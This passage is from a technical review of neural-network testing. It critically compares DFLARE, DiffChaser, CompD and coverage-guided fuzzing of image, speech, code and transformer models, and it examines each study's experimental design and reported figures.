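D(x) − D(b) ≥ δ · (O(b) − O(x)).

The following table applies this rule to four possible images, each compared with a current best for which D = 0.0500.

| D of new image | Is it new? | H | Best has O recomputed (H = 50) | Best was new and keeps O = 1 (H = 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0495 | Yes | 50.5 | Kept | Rejected |
| 0.0480 | Yes | 49 | Rejected | Rejected |
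| 0.0505 | No | 50.5 | Kept | Rejected |
| 0.0510 | No | 51 | Kept | Kept |

With recomputation, each new image may lower D by up to 0.001, so fifty such steps could take D from 0.05 back to zero. This lets the search drift away from an image that no available mutation can improve. With a stored score, H never falls during the search, so D can never be more than 0.001 below a level it has already reached. The stored score also means that an image that isn't new must raise D by at least 0.001 to replace a best image that was new.

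The paper doesn't make clear which version the tool uses. Its pseudocode calls the scoring function on the current best in every round, which suggests that the tool recomputes the score. Tian and colleagues write that DFLARE queries the models only once per round, which is consistent with both versions because the tool could reuse the old probabilities and repeat only the lookup. Anyone reimplementing the method can check test_gen_main.py, which contains the main search logic in the repository.

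Removing the novelty term reduced the average success rate from 100% to about 83%. The removal would have made little difference if the tool stored O and nearly every mutation counted as new, because both sides of most comparisons would then have had the extra point. So either the tool recomputes O, or a good share of the images fail the novelty test. If it recomputes O, some of the apparent benefit of novelty may come from tolerating small losses, and a fixed tolerance with no record of earlier outputs might work nearly as well.

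### Choosing among six mutation operators

DFLARE uses the same six operators as DiffChaser: random pixel changes, Gaussian noise, multiplicative noise, and average, Gaussian and median blur. It gives each operator a value v equal to the share of its uses that raised the score, then ranks the operators from best to worst. An untried operator has a value of zero and starts at the bottom.

The choice of the next operator follows the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample options in proportion to their merit when their exact probabilities are unknown. The tool proposes one of the six at random. If the last operator was at rank k_old and the proposal is at rank k_new, it accepts the proposal with probability

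(1 − p)^(k_new − k_old), where p = 1/6.

A move to a better-ranked operator gives a value above 1, so the tool always accepts it. If the last operator ranked first and the proposed one ranks fourth, the acceptance probability is (5/6)³, or about 0.58. The tool accepts even a move from the best operator to the worst 40% of the time. After a rejection, it keeps proposing operators until it accepts one.

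This preference is mild. If the ranking never changed, the rule would choose the top operator about 20% of the time and the bottom one about 12%, compared with 17% for each under random choice. When Tian and colleagues chose operators at random instead, they still got a 100% success rate, but needed 1.05 times as many queries on average and 1.09 times as much time. The ranked choice was faster on 17 of 21 model pairs. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.00036, which is good evidence that the difference is real, though small.

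Short searches also leave little time to learn which operators work. On several model pairs, DFLARE needs only four or five queries, fewer than the number of operators. Tian and colleagues suggest this is one reason random choice was slightly faster on the other four pairs. The ranking might be more useful with dozens of operators or much longer searches, but they didn't test either.

### The comparison with DiffChaser

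Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of original and compressed models. Three pairs came from DiffChaser's developers, and three more used quantized ImageNet classifiers from the PyTorch library. Tian's team made the other 15, for digits and small colour photographs, by pruning, quantization or distillation. They ran each experiment five times with different random choices, using 500 seeds and a limit of 180 seconds per seed. A query is one run of both models on one image.

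DFLARE found a triggering input for every seed in every run. On average it needed 24.99 queries and 0.52 seconds, compared with 3,642.50 queries and 52.23 seconds for DiffChaser. The next table gives results for eight of the pairs.

| Original model | Compression | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser queries | DiffChaser success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 8-bit quantization | 84 | 5,812 | 99.4% |
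| LeNet-5 (digits) | 8-bit quantization | 117 | 6,041 | 99.7% |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | Pruning | 18 | 6,173 | 99.4% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Distillation | 4 | 2,097 | 99.9% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Quantization | 10 | 1,511 | 74.1% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | Quantization | 26 | 2,129 | 80.1% |
| Inception (ImageNet) | Quantization | 21 | 1,809 | 20.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 (ImageNet) | Quantization | 34 | 2,030 | 12.0% |

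DiffChaser's averages count only the seeds on which it succeeded. It therefore took longer on ImageNet than the table suggests, because most of its searches there ran to the time limit and found nothing. DFLARE also kept its 100% success rate when Tian and colleagues used every suitable test image as a seed. They didn't repeat that experiment with DiffChaser because it would have taken too long.

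The gap in queries is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the quality of the two scores. DiffChaser starts by making 1,000 altered copies of the seed and evaluates many candidates in each round, while DFLARE evaluates one image at a time and can stop after the first. When four mutations are enough to make a distilled model disagree with its original, almost any search that tests one image at a time will use far fewer queries than DiffChaser, whatever score it uses.

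The ImageNet results have a similar problem. Tian and colleagues attribute DiffChaser's failures mainly to k-uncertainty, which doesn't compare the two models. But DiffChaser's successful searches on ImageNet took 158 to 164 seconds on average, close to the limit of 180, so many of the failed searches may have needed more time. To separate the effect of the score from that of the search method, researchers could use k-uncertainty in DFLARE's loop with the same time limit.

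The two tools may also have had different limits on how far they could change an image. DFLARE clips pixels to the legal range but doesn't limit distance from the seed, so changes can build up over a long search. DiffChaser normally does limit that distance. Tian and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and if those included the limit, DFLARE could produce images that DiffChaser couldn't. This matters most for the 8-bit copies of LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, where DFLARE needed around a hundred mutations on average. Tian and colleagues argue that DFLARE's operators imitate real conditions such as dirt on a lens, but they don't report asking people whether the images were still readable.

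The DFLARE evaluation included a check for repeated images. In 77 of the 105 experiments (21 pairs with five runs each), no two triggering inputs were identical. In the other 28, an average of 99% of the images were unique. However, the check counts two images as different if a single pixel differs, which random noise almost guarantees. It therefore can't show whether the triggering inputs expose many different weaknesses or one weakness many times.

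### Running times that do not fit together

A second set of timings in the paper conflicts with the averages. Tian and colleagues repeated the search with time limits of 15, 10 and 5 seconds, using all the test images from the digit and CIFAR-10 datasets. DFLARE succeeded on every seed within 5 seconds for 14 of the 18 pairs. The other four pairs all involved quantized models.

| Quantized model | Average time in the main experiment | Success within 5 s | Within 10 s | Within 15 s |
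|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, from DiffChaser | 0.509 s | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.685 s | 89.12% | 99.30% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 1.183 s | 40.06% | 79.30% | 95.87% |
| PlainNet-20 | 0.470 s | 10.90% | 43.76% | 76.93% |

The average search time and the success rates reported for PlainNet-20 can't describe searches under the same conditions. If the average is 0.470 seconds, at most 9.4% of searches could have taken longer than 5 seconds, because that many would already account for the whole average. The second experiment implies that 89.1% did. Its three success rates imply an average of at least 8.4 seconds, about 18 times the reported value. The figures for VGG-16 conflict in the same way. The reported average allows at most 23.7% of searches to exceed 5 seconds, but 59.9% failed to finish in that time.

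Different seeds are unlikely to explain why the two sets of timings differ, because the main experiment drew its 500 seeds at random from the same test sets. The second experiment may have run on a slower or busier machine, or its timings may have included work such as loading the models. Tian and colleagues explain that quantized models take longer than pruned or distilled ones because quantization changes a model less, but they don't explain the difference between the two experiments.

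Query counts are safer to compare than running times because they don't depend on the speed of the machine. DFLARE also has a very large advantage over DiffChaser in query counts. The timing figures are less useful to a developer who wants to know how long a test will take, particularly for quantized models.

### Gradients as an alternative to novelty

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, approached the same task with gradients. Their tool, CompD, takes the original model's label c for an image and tries to increase

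f(x)[c] − g(x)[c],

the original model's confidence in that label minus the compressed model's. This is *DeepXplore*'s disagreement objective for two models, with λ₁ = 1 and the compressed model always chosen as the one to mislead. DFLARE's D measures nearly the same gap but ignores its sign, so a search can also increase D by making the original model less confident.

CompD changes the whole image in the direction of the gradient, limits the size of the change, and repeats this ten times per seed. For pruned models, it also selects a neuron that is active in the original model but not in the pruned copy, and adds that neuron's value in the copy to the objective. It does not record earlier outputs or reward new ones.

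With 5,000 seeds and ten steps each, CompD produced 50,000 images per model pair. Between 554 and 2,751 of them changed the compressed model's label but not the original's. One pruned network had the same accuracy as its original, 95.80%, but labeled 1,959 of these images differently. Li and colleagues saved the images as ordinary picture files before counting, because rounding pixel values to whole numbers can change some predictions. This is particularly important when two models are nearly identical, because a very small change in pixel values may determine whether their labels differ.

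The CompD results can't establish whether gradients work better than DFLARE's score. CompD can generate several disagreements from one seed, while DFLARE stops after one, and CompD's count excludes cases in which the mutation changed the original model's label. Li and colleagues treat DFLARE as parallel work and distinguish CompD by its use of gradients. Tian and colleagues didn't test DiverGet and BET, two other tools for compressed models, because the software wasn't available, so they measured DFLARE's advantage only over DiffChaser. DFLARE's practical advantage over CompD is that it works when a tester can obtain only output probabilities, whereas CompD needs gradients.

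## Whether coverage guidance finds more errors than unguided mutation

Researchers have defended coverage scores with three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Test sets with higher coverage reveal more errors.
- Retraining a network on inputs that raise coverage produces a better network.
- A search that keeps mutations because they raise coverage finds more errors than unguided mutation at the same cost.

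The claim that coverage guidance finds more errors than unguided mutation is the only claim about coverage as a fitness score. Testing it requires a comparison with unguided mutation that uses the same seeds, operators, distortion limits and number of model runs. The main studies of vision models rarely include this comparison.

### Coverage and the errors in a test set

*DeepXplore* first made the case for neuron coverage by comparing it with code coverage. A single image usually runs all of a network's code, but all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. The comparison didn't count errors, so it can't show that test sets with higher neuron coverage find more of them.

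Doubts about the link between coverage and finding errors had appeared by 2019. Most concerned structural criteria, which count parts of the network such as neurons or sections of a neuron's range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) separates these from non-structural criteria. Zenan Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural criteria could be misleading. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cast similar doubt on coverage as a sign of robustness, a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change.

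Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but attribute the problems to the older criteria, which they think divide continuous outputs arbitrarily and treat each neuron as independent. They proposed NLC, the sum of covariances within each layer, as a better criterion and tested it on sets with known numbers of errors. They attacked a network's training images with CW and with PGD, which repeats small gradient steps within a fixed limit, and more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. They then measured how much coverage each set added to that of the training data. These are the results for ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

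| Set of images | Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | k-multisection (k = 100) | Boundary coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 2.15 points | 8.52 points | 0 | 1.0 |
| CW adversarial examples | 0.90 points | 0 | 3.94 points | 2.4 |
| PGD adversarial examples | 1.43 points | 0 | 13.83 points | 22.9 |

The network misclassified fewer than 8% of the ordinary test images and nearly all the adversarial ones. Yet the ordinary images added more neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, so higher coverage on these two criteria went with fewer errors. The adversarial images raised boundary coverage and NLC more than the ordinary images did.

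A control experiment suggests that boundary coverage responds to unusual activations whether or not they cause errors. Yuan and colleagues added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images without changing the network's predictions. CW noise raised boundary coverage by 3.33 points, almost as much as the successful attacks did. NLC rose by only 0.13, compared with 1.0 for the full test set.

Kim and colleagues reject both experiments' assumption that a good criterion must give a higher score to a set with more errors. A set of only edge cases can reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. In conventional software, a single test that triggers a fault usually has lower coverage than a full suite that triggers none. They also consider the harmless noisy images useful because the noise moves the images closer to a decision boundary, where further training might change the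 label.

Results from Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzing experiments, described later in this section, support the distinction. On house numbers and traffic signs, every set of misclassified images their fuzzer produced scored lower than the original test set on two of the three versions of surprise coverage. For house numbers, likelihood-based surprise coverage was 68.6% for the original set and at most 56.6% for the generated sets. The original set contained the familiar inputs needed to fill the lower buckets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the generated sets scored higher than the original, so the relation between errors and coverage can reverse between datasets.

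### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Coverage may still measure how varied a test set is, even if it doesn't count errors. To test this, Yuan and colleagues made two sets of noisy copies from 100 test images, one with 10,000 copies and the other with 100,000. They assumed a good criterion would rank the 10,000 real test images highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. On ResNet50 and CIFAR-10, the real images added 8.52 points of k-multisection coverage, the smaller set of copies added 26.96 and the larger set added 28.37. NLC gave the expected order on all six combinations of network and image dataset.

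They conclude that the older criteria mostly respond to the number of inputs. That doesn't fit the k-multisection result well, since ten times as many copies added only another 1.41 points. The noise itself seems to have moved neurons into new sections, and 10,000 copies covered most of the sections it could reach.

Kim and colleagues object that the ranking depends on how diversity is defined. Noisy copies that look identical to a person can produce very different activations, so by that measure they may be diverse. The same sets can rank differently depending on whether distance is measured between pixels, another model's features or neuron outputs. The experiment therefore shows that NLC matches a human idea of variety, which may be useful for choosing a test set, but it doesn't show that such variety helps a search find errors.

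Whether coverage guidance generally finds more errors than unguided mutation remains an open question. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list the correlation between structural coverage and testing goals as an open challenge and call for standardized evaluation.

### Coverage and the quality of a retrained model

Yan and colleagues tested the claim about retraining in 2020. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, with more networks and a dataset of satellite images. They split the training data into parts and mutated each part with DeepHunter's operators. They kept the mutated images that raised coverage and that the network misclassified, and added them to the training data in stages. They then retrained the original network on each of the resulting datasets, which had progressively higher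 coverage.

They judged the retrained networks on 11 measures related to adversarial examples, including how often the examples fooled a network, how confident it was in the wrong label, and how much an attack had to change the image. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that none of the measures improved steadily as coverage rose.

Requiring improvement at every stage is a strict standard, because random variation between training runs could hide a real benefit. The design also couldn't have shown that coverage caused an improvement, because the later datasets had more images as well as higher coverage.

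Yang and colleagues dealt with this second problem by comparing networks retrained on misclassified images that raised coverage with networks retrained on misclassified images that did not. After each round, they ran the fuzzer on the newly retrained network instead of the original. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly on any of the 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. With only 13 combinations of network and dataset, the tests could have missed a small difference, but they provide no evidence that developers should prefer errors that raise coverage.

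### Coverage terms and gradient attacks

Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer to testing guidance in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). According to Yang and colleagues, the study added a term to PGD that rewarded higher neuron coverage, and this made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. The result agrees with the timings in *DeepXplore*, where more weight on the neuron term delayed the first disagreement on every dataset. Both results concern gradient searches, which can already follow the gradient toward an error. Coverage might help more in a search without gradients.

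Yang and colleagues also found that the gradient attacks PGD and FGSM caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). Restricting DeepHunter to pixel changes, or to operators such as rotation and blur, did not significantly change its results (p = 0.45).

Gradient attacks such as PGD use information that neither DeepHunter nor unguided mutation has, so DeepHunter could lose to PGD and still beat an unguided search. This makes the comparison weak evidence against coverage guidance, though it is sometimes treated as such. Retraining a network on gradient-based examples made its accuracy on DeepHunter's images slightly worse, so DeepHunter also found failures that the attacks did not prepare the network for. That benefit may come entirely from DeepHunter's choice of mutations. We can't tell what the coverage score added without a comparison to an unguided version of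 the same tool.

### A comparison with random mutation

Yuan and colleagues included a random baseline. They started from 1,000 test images and mutated them by changing contrast and brightness, shifting, scaling, rotating, blurring, and applying artistic styles. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds or six hours. In the guided runs, the tool tried up to 50 mutations per round and kept the first valid one that raised coverage.

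For each ResNet50 run, the table gives the number of errors and the number of images kept. The top-k patterns score counts distinct combinations of the most active neurons, and cluster coverage counts activation vectors far from earlier ones.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: errors / kept | ImageNet: errors / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
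| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuron boundary | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Strong activation | 5 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 844 / 1,458 | 3,127 / 3,967 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| Cluster coverage | 37 / 52 | 7,902 / 10,000 |
| LSC | 73 / 93 | 7,246 / 10,000 |
| DSC | 743 / 889 | 24 / 31 |
| MDSC | 210 / 284 | not run |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

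On CIFAR-10, only NLC and top-k patterns found more errors than random mutation. On ImageNet, cluster coverage and LSC also found more. The errors found with NLC were more varied, involving 732 different wrong labels on ImageNet compared with 595 for random mutation. NLC's images also scored as more natural on two automatic measures of image quality.

Kim and colleagues reject the rest of the evaluation but call this experiment properly designed. It is a much more direct test than the correlation studies, but its conditions were unequal in ways that affect the result.

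Both methods had the same number of rounds, but random mutation got one try per round, or 10,000 in total, while each guided run could have made up to 500,000 tries and so may have run the model far more often. Being able to reject up to 49 images before keeping one gives the guided search a considerable advantage if its score favours images that are harder to classify.

The random run also skipped the validity check. Guided runs accepted an image only if fewer than 20% of its pixels had changed or if no pixel had changed by more than 40% of the full range. Without this check, random mutation could make larger changes, which may have produced extra errors and probably expl
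ain part of its lower image quality.

The counting rule puts the stricter criteria at a disadvantage. The tool keeps an image only if it raises coverage, so errors that add no coverage aren't counted. If the run guided by neuron coverage on CIFAR-10 completed all its rounds, the tool kept no image in 8,183 of them and rejected more than 409,000 mutations in those rounds. Since nearly half of the random mutations caused errors, many of the rejected images probably did too. The usual generation loop saves errors before checking coverage, so it would have kept them.

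The zeros for k-multisection coverage are especially odd. In the diversity experiment, noisy copies of 100 images raised that score by almost 27 points on the same network. Yuan and colleagues attribute the older criteria's poor results to modern networks keeping neuron outputs within narrow ranges, which makes it hard for a mutation to activate a new neuron. That may apply to the boundary criteria, but k-multisection coverage rises when outputs reach new sections within the usual range. The different mutation operators might explain some of the contrast, but hardly a complete absence of new sections.

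On ImageNet, the search guided by top-k patterns is a better-matched baseline, though an unintended one. In the diversity experiment, each of 50,000 noisy images counted as a new pattern on this network. A search guided by that score therefore accepts almost any valid image, which makes it close to unguided mutation with a validity check. The top-k search found 7,190 errors, and NLC found 9,975. NLC therefore still leads when both runs use the same distortion limit, but the runs still differ in the number of attempts. A fair comparison would give both searches the same number of model runs and count every error.

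### FuzzInsight's 84 setups

In 2026, Vekariya and colleagues compared guidance criteria on a larger scale. They combined seven criteria with three rules for choosing seeds and ran each of the 21 combinations on four datasets: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, GTSRB traffic signs and CIFAR-100 photographs. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, three versions of surprise coverage and LSCD, which measures distance from the average activations of an image's class. Each run lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

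The seeds were all the test images the network classified correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 per dataset. Mutations included fog, rain, blur and lighting changes. The tool set no limit on pixel distance because such effects change most of the image. It counted every misclassified mutated image as an error, or "corner case".

#### How many seeds contributed

The rules TensorFuzz and DeepHunter use to choose seeds don't limit how often the search can return to descendants of the same original seed. To spread the search over more of the available images, a new rule called Equalized Sampling skips a seed once the tool has mutated its family more than 100 times.

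On average, 77.58% of the original seeds led to at least one error with Equalized Sampling, compared with 64.61% for DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% for TensorFuzz's. The advantage over DeepHunter varied widely, with rates of 83.10% and 65.00% on traffic signs but 48.82% and 48.10% on house numbers.

Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many house numbers failed to produce new coverage regardless of which rule chose them. The iteration limit could explain part of this more simply, because if each iteration starts from one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 house numbers.

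By the same arithmetic, the limit of 100 probably has little effect. On average, the tool could choose each family only about twice on CIFAR-100 and less than once on SVHN. Setting the limit anywhere between 50 and 250 changed seed use by only about one percentage point. The benefit may come mainly from working through the queue in order.

#### Running time

Running time depended heavily on the choice of criterion. Averaged over the datasets, a run guided by LSCD took about 128 minutes, compared with 148 for LSC and 152 for MDSC. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long as LSCD, and k-multisection coverage took nearly 25 times as long, at two days, four hours and 29 minutes. On CIFAR-100, k-multisection coverage took six and a half days, compared with 126 minutes for LSCD.

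These ratios, including the factor of 25, depend on the software and settings as well as on the criteria. LSCD is fast because it does little calculation, but the FuzzInsight experiments also computed it and the surprise scores from the small final layer, while dividing every neuron's range into 1,500 sections. When Yuan and colleagues rewrote the older criteria as matrix operations, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections took 8.3 seconds for 10,000 images and LSC took 37.3 seconds, the reverse of their order in the FuzzInsight experiments.

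#### Coverage reached

Runs guided by different criteria ended with similar coverage, usually within about five percentage points of the best result. Coverage measured by one criterion often rose further when the search had a different objective. The table shows the k-multisection coverage of the final images.

| Dataset | Original test set | Guided by k-multisection coverage | Guided by LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
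| MNIST | 76.76% | 80.20% | 80.87% |
| SVHN | 69.44% | 85.15% | 88.66% |
| GTSRB | 75.62% | 84.83% | 87.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.94% | 75.83% | 79.83% |

LSCD guidance also produced higher neuron coverage than neuron-coverage guidance on all four datasets, and higher boundary coverage than boundary-coverage guidance. Vekariya and colleagues take this as evidence that exploring sparse regions of the final layer exercises the whole network. A more sceptical reading is that the neuron and boundary scores barely guided their searches, so the coverage came mostly from the mutations themselves.

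Oddly, on every dataset, k-multisection coverage rises or stays level as the guiding criterion changes from k-multisection to boundary coverage, LSC, DSC and LSCD, in that order. Strong activation coverage follows the same pattern. This could happen if the later criteria produced larger sets of images, since more images can reach more sections, or if the evaluation carried coverage over from one set to the next. Repeating the measurement with sets of equal size, and resetting coverage before each one, would show whether either explanation is right.

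#### Retraining

Retraining raised average accuracy on held-out fuzzed images from 2.82% to 80.36%. Gains ranged from 61.51 percentage points on SVHN to 86.78 on MNIST, and the choice of criterion made little difference. Accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 points. The paper gives the largest loss, on traffic signs, as 2.35 points in one place and as much as 3.1 in another. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points.

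The starting accuracy was close to zero because the fuzzer had selected images the network got wrong. The retraining images, the held-out fuzzed images and the original test images also share sources, so the figures may overstate how well the improvement would carry over to new pictures.

Seed choice had a much larger effect than the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-100, retraining on images generated with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84.05 points, compared with 77.40 for DeepHunter's seed-selection rule and 23.95 for TensorFuzz's. With TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images fell by 42.77 points, probably because the network had trained on many variations of very few pictures.

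#### The missing baseline

None of the 84 setups used unguided mutation, so the experiments can't show that any of the seven coverage criteria is better than none. The rows labelled "original" in the coverage results are for the unaltered test set, so comparing against them shows the effect of fuzzing as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage score. The experiments can compare the criteria with one another, and they give a good reason to choose one that takes little compute.

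The seven scores are quite different but gave similar results. All seven may guide the search equally well, or the score may hardly matter and the mutations and seed rule may account for nearly all the errors found. The second explanation is plausible because errors were so common that a search would need little guidance from a score to find them. The fuzzer found 923,289 misclassified images on CIFAR-100, which is almost three per iteration even if that total covers all 21 runs on the dataset.

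An unguided run would be easy to add. It would use Equalized Sampling and the same mutations, keep or discard harmless images at random, and run for the same 128 minutes as LSCD. Because it would not calculate coverage, it could test more images in that time.

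## Speech, code and language models

In the comparisons of guided and unguided mutation on vision models, outputs are easy to check because the network gives each image one label, which is either right or wrong. A speech recognizer returns a sentence, a code summarizer returns a description of a program, and a language model may return several paragraphs. The generation loop still works for these models, but a tester needs different mutation operators and another way to decide whether an output is wrong.

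Some models read a sequence but return a single label. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) presents coverage criteria for recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and update an internal state as they go. The method groups similar states. Its criteria are based on the network's states when it finishes reading the test inputs, and some also take the labels into account. Golshanrad and Faghih tried the method on handwritten digits and on recordings of eight spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left". Each recording has one correct label, so a tester can compare outputs just as with images.

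### Comparing two sequences

Under the strictest rule for sequences, two outputs agree only if every word matches, so longer outputs disagree more often. If two models have a 1% chance of choosing different words, independently at each position, they will disagree somewhere in 18% of 20-word sentences and 87% of 200-word answers.

Differences also spread when a model writes one word at a time, because each word depends on those before it. Suppose an original model gives "big" a probability of 0.51 and "large" 0.49, and its compressed copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51. If both models pick the likeliest word, they choose different words and may continue quite differently, even though their probabilities are almost equal. Language models often pick at random among the likely words instead, so a single model can give two different answers to the same prompt.

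To keep one difference in output from causing others, a tester can give both models the same fixed text and compare their next-word probabilities at every position. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all positions could serve as a fitness score for a language model and its quantized copy. This method requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't show whether answers the models generate on their own would mean the same thing.

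Other measures give partial credit. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how many short runs of words an output shares with a reference text. It still penalizes harmless rewording: "they called off the meeting" has only two words in common with "the meeting was cancelled". For a model that suggests names for pieces of code, a common measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of suggested words that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct words that the model suggested):

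F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct name is getFileName and the model outputs getName, then precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The tester decides whether an F1 of 0.8 counts as an error.

Mutating text is also riskier than adding faint noise to an image, which rarely changes what the image shows. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided swapping words, which can turn "a man with a telescope" into "a telescope with a man".

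### Speech recognition

Tian and colleagues tried DFLARE on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recognizer. They compared the original models from two releases with their quantized copies. DFLARE changed the recordings with four operators, which stretched them in time, shifted their pitch, moved them earlier or later, or adjusted their volume. DeepSpeech's developers use the same operations to vary their training data. A recording counted as a triggering input if the two transcripts differed in any word. In one case, the original model's transcript had "assumed" where the quantized copy's had "summed".

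The experiment ran five times on 500 recordings, with a limit of 180 seconds per recording. DFLARE found a triggering input for every recording. It needed an average of 5.88 queries on one pair of models and 8.42 on the other, which took about five seconds. DiffChaser succeeded on about 95.5% of recordings and needed 215 and 223 queries, which took almost 170 seconds.

These results show that the search procedure works on speech, but they are weak evidence that DFLARE's fitness score helps. As with some of the distilled image models, DFLARE needed so few mutations that an unguided search might have done nearly as well. The word-by-word rule makes disagreements easy to find, because one changed word anywhere in the transcript counts as a disagreement. Tian and colleagues describe how they changed the operators and the comparison, but not how they adapted the score, which uses one top-1 probability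 per model, to whole sentences.

Tian and colleagues also trained a small repair network to correct the compressed models' outputs. It had some success with image labels but failed on speech. For an image, it chooses from at most 1,000 labels, whereas a transcript can contain any of about 977,000 words, which must also be in the right order.

### Changing a program without changing what it does

Programs are harder to mutate than recordings because one misplaced character can stop a program from compiling. In *CoCoFuzzing*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) wrote ten operators intended to change the text of a Java method without changing its behaviour. Five insert code that can never run, such as a loop whose condition is always false. The other five declare an unused variable, repeat an assignment, rename a variable, add a number to a value and subtract it again, or add and subtract zero.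 If the method's behaviour is unchanged, its correct name and summary still apply, so the tester can reuse them as the oracle.

Even these operators can change a program's result. Wei and colleagues repeat an assignment only if it contains no method call, but as described, this rule would allow a tool to repeat x = x + 1, which would add 1 twice.

Adding too much useless code also makes a program unrealistic. On average, inserted code made up 9.25% of a method after one mutation and nearly 60% after ten. Wei and colleagues therefore allow at most three mutations per seed, which keeps the average below 30%. They chose this level because earlier research had found that about 28% of the code in real projects was noise.

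To choose a mutation, CoCoFuzzing applies all ten operators to the current program and runs the model on each result. It keeps the version that activates the most neurons not already activated by the seed or the mutations kept from it. It starts a new record of activated neurons for each seed, so a neuron can count as new even if programs from other seeds have already activated it. The baseline applies three randomly chosen operators in a row.

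Wei and colleagues tested NeuralCodeSum, a model that writes English summaries of Java methods, and CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC, which predict method names. They started from 1,000 methods for each model. Lower scores mean that the models performed worse on the mutated programs.

| Model | Measure | Original programs | Random mutation | Guided mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum | BLEU × 100 | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 |
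| CODE2SEQ | F1 (%) | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 |
| CODE2VEC | F1 (%) | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 |

Guided mutation lowered every score more than the random baseline did, but it also ran the models more often. With ten operators and three steps, it could test up to 30 versions of each seed and keep three, while the baseline made only three and kept them all.

The guided search may also simply have chosen the most disruptive operators more often. On CODE2SEQ, each of the five operators that insert unreachable code activated 52 to 56 new neurons on average and lowered F1 to between 58.65% and 64.67%. The other five activated 11 to 39 new neurons and left F1 above 68%. A search that maximizes the number of newly activated neurons will therefore insert unreachable code most of the time, whereas random choice will do so about half the time. A tester might get much of the same benefit by always inserting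 unreachable code, without measuring neuron activation.

NeuralCodeSum was far more fragile than the other two models. Adding and subtracting zero lowered its BLEU score from 40.82 to 8.84, while renaming a variable lowered it only to 37.08. Wei and colleagues point out that NeuralCodeSum processes a method as one string of tokens, and most of their operators make that string longer. The other two models also use the program's grammatical structure, which makes them less sensitive to added text.

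### Coverage in transformer language models

Ren and colleagues tested coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. Their main results cover three models:

- BERT, with 110 million parameters, which they used to classify text.
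- T5, with 220 million, which turns one text into another.
- Llama-2, with 7 billion, which writes text by continuing what it has read.

The classification tasks were to identify the topic of a news story, judge whether a film review was positive, and decide whether two questions meant the same thing or whether one sentence followed from another. T5 and Llama-2 also did translation and summarization. The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage and two versions of NLC. One version of NLC includes every input, and the other skips inputs that would lower the score.

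A transformer produces a separate set of activations for every token, so a longer text gives each neuron more values. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's values over the whole text. This makes texts of different lengths comparable and saves computation, but it can hide a high value for one token. If a neuron outputs 0.1 for three tokens and 0.9 for a fourth, its average is 0.3, so it counts as inactive under a threshold of 0.5.

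#### Errors compared with harmless noise

To test whether the criteria respond to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that each model classified correctly. They altered words or characters to make two more sets of 5,000, one in which the model's label changed and one in which it didn't. In one pair of questions, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the label, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't.

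Both sets raised coverage by almost the same amount. According to the abstract, the erroneous texts added 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The body of the paper also gives 0.28, and the rounded figures in its table give about 0.23. By any of these figures, nearly all the extra coverage came from altering the text, whether or not the alteration caused an error.

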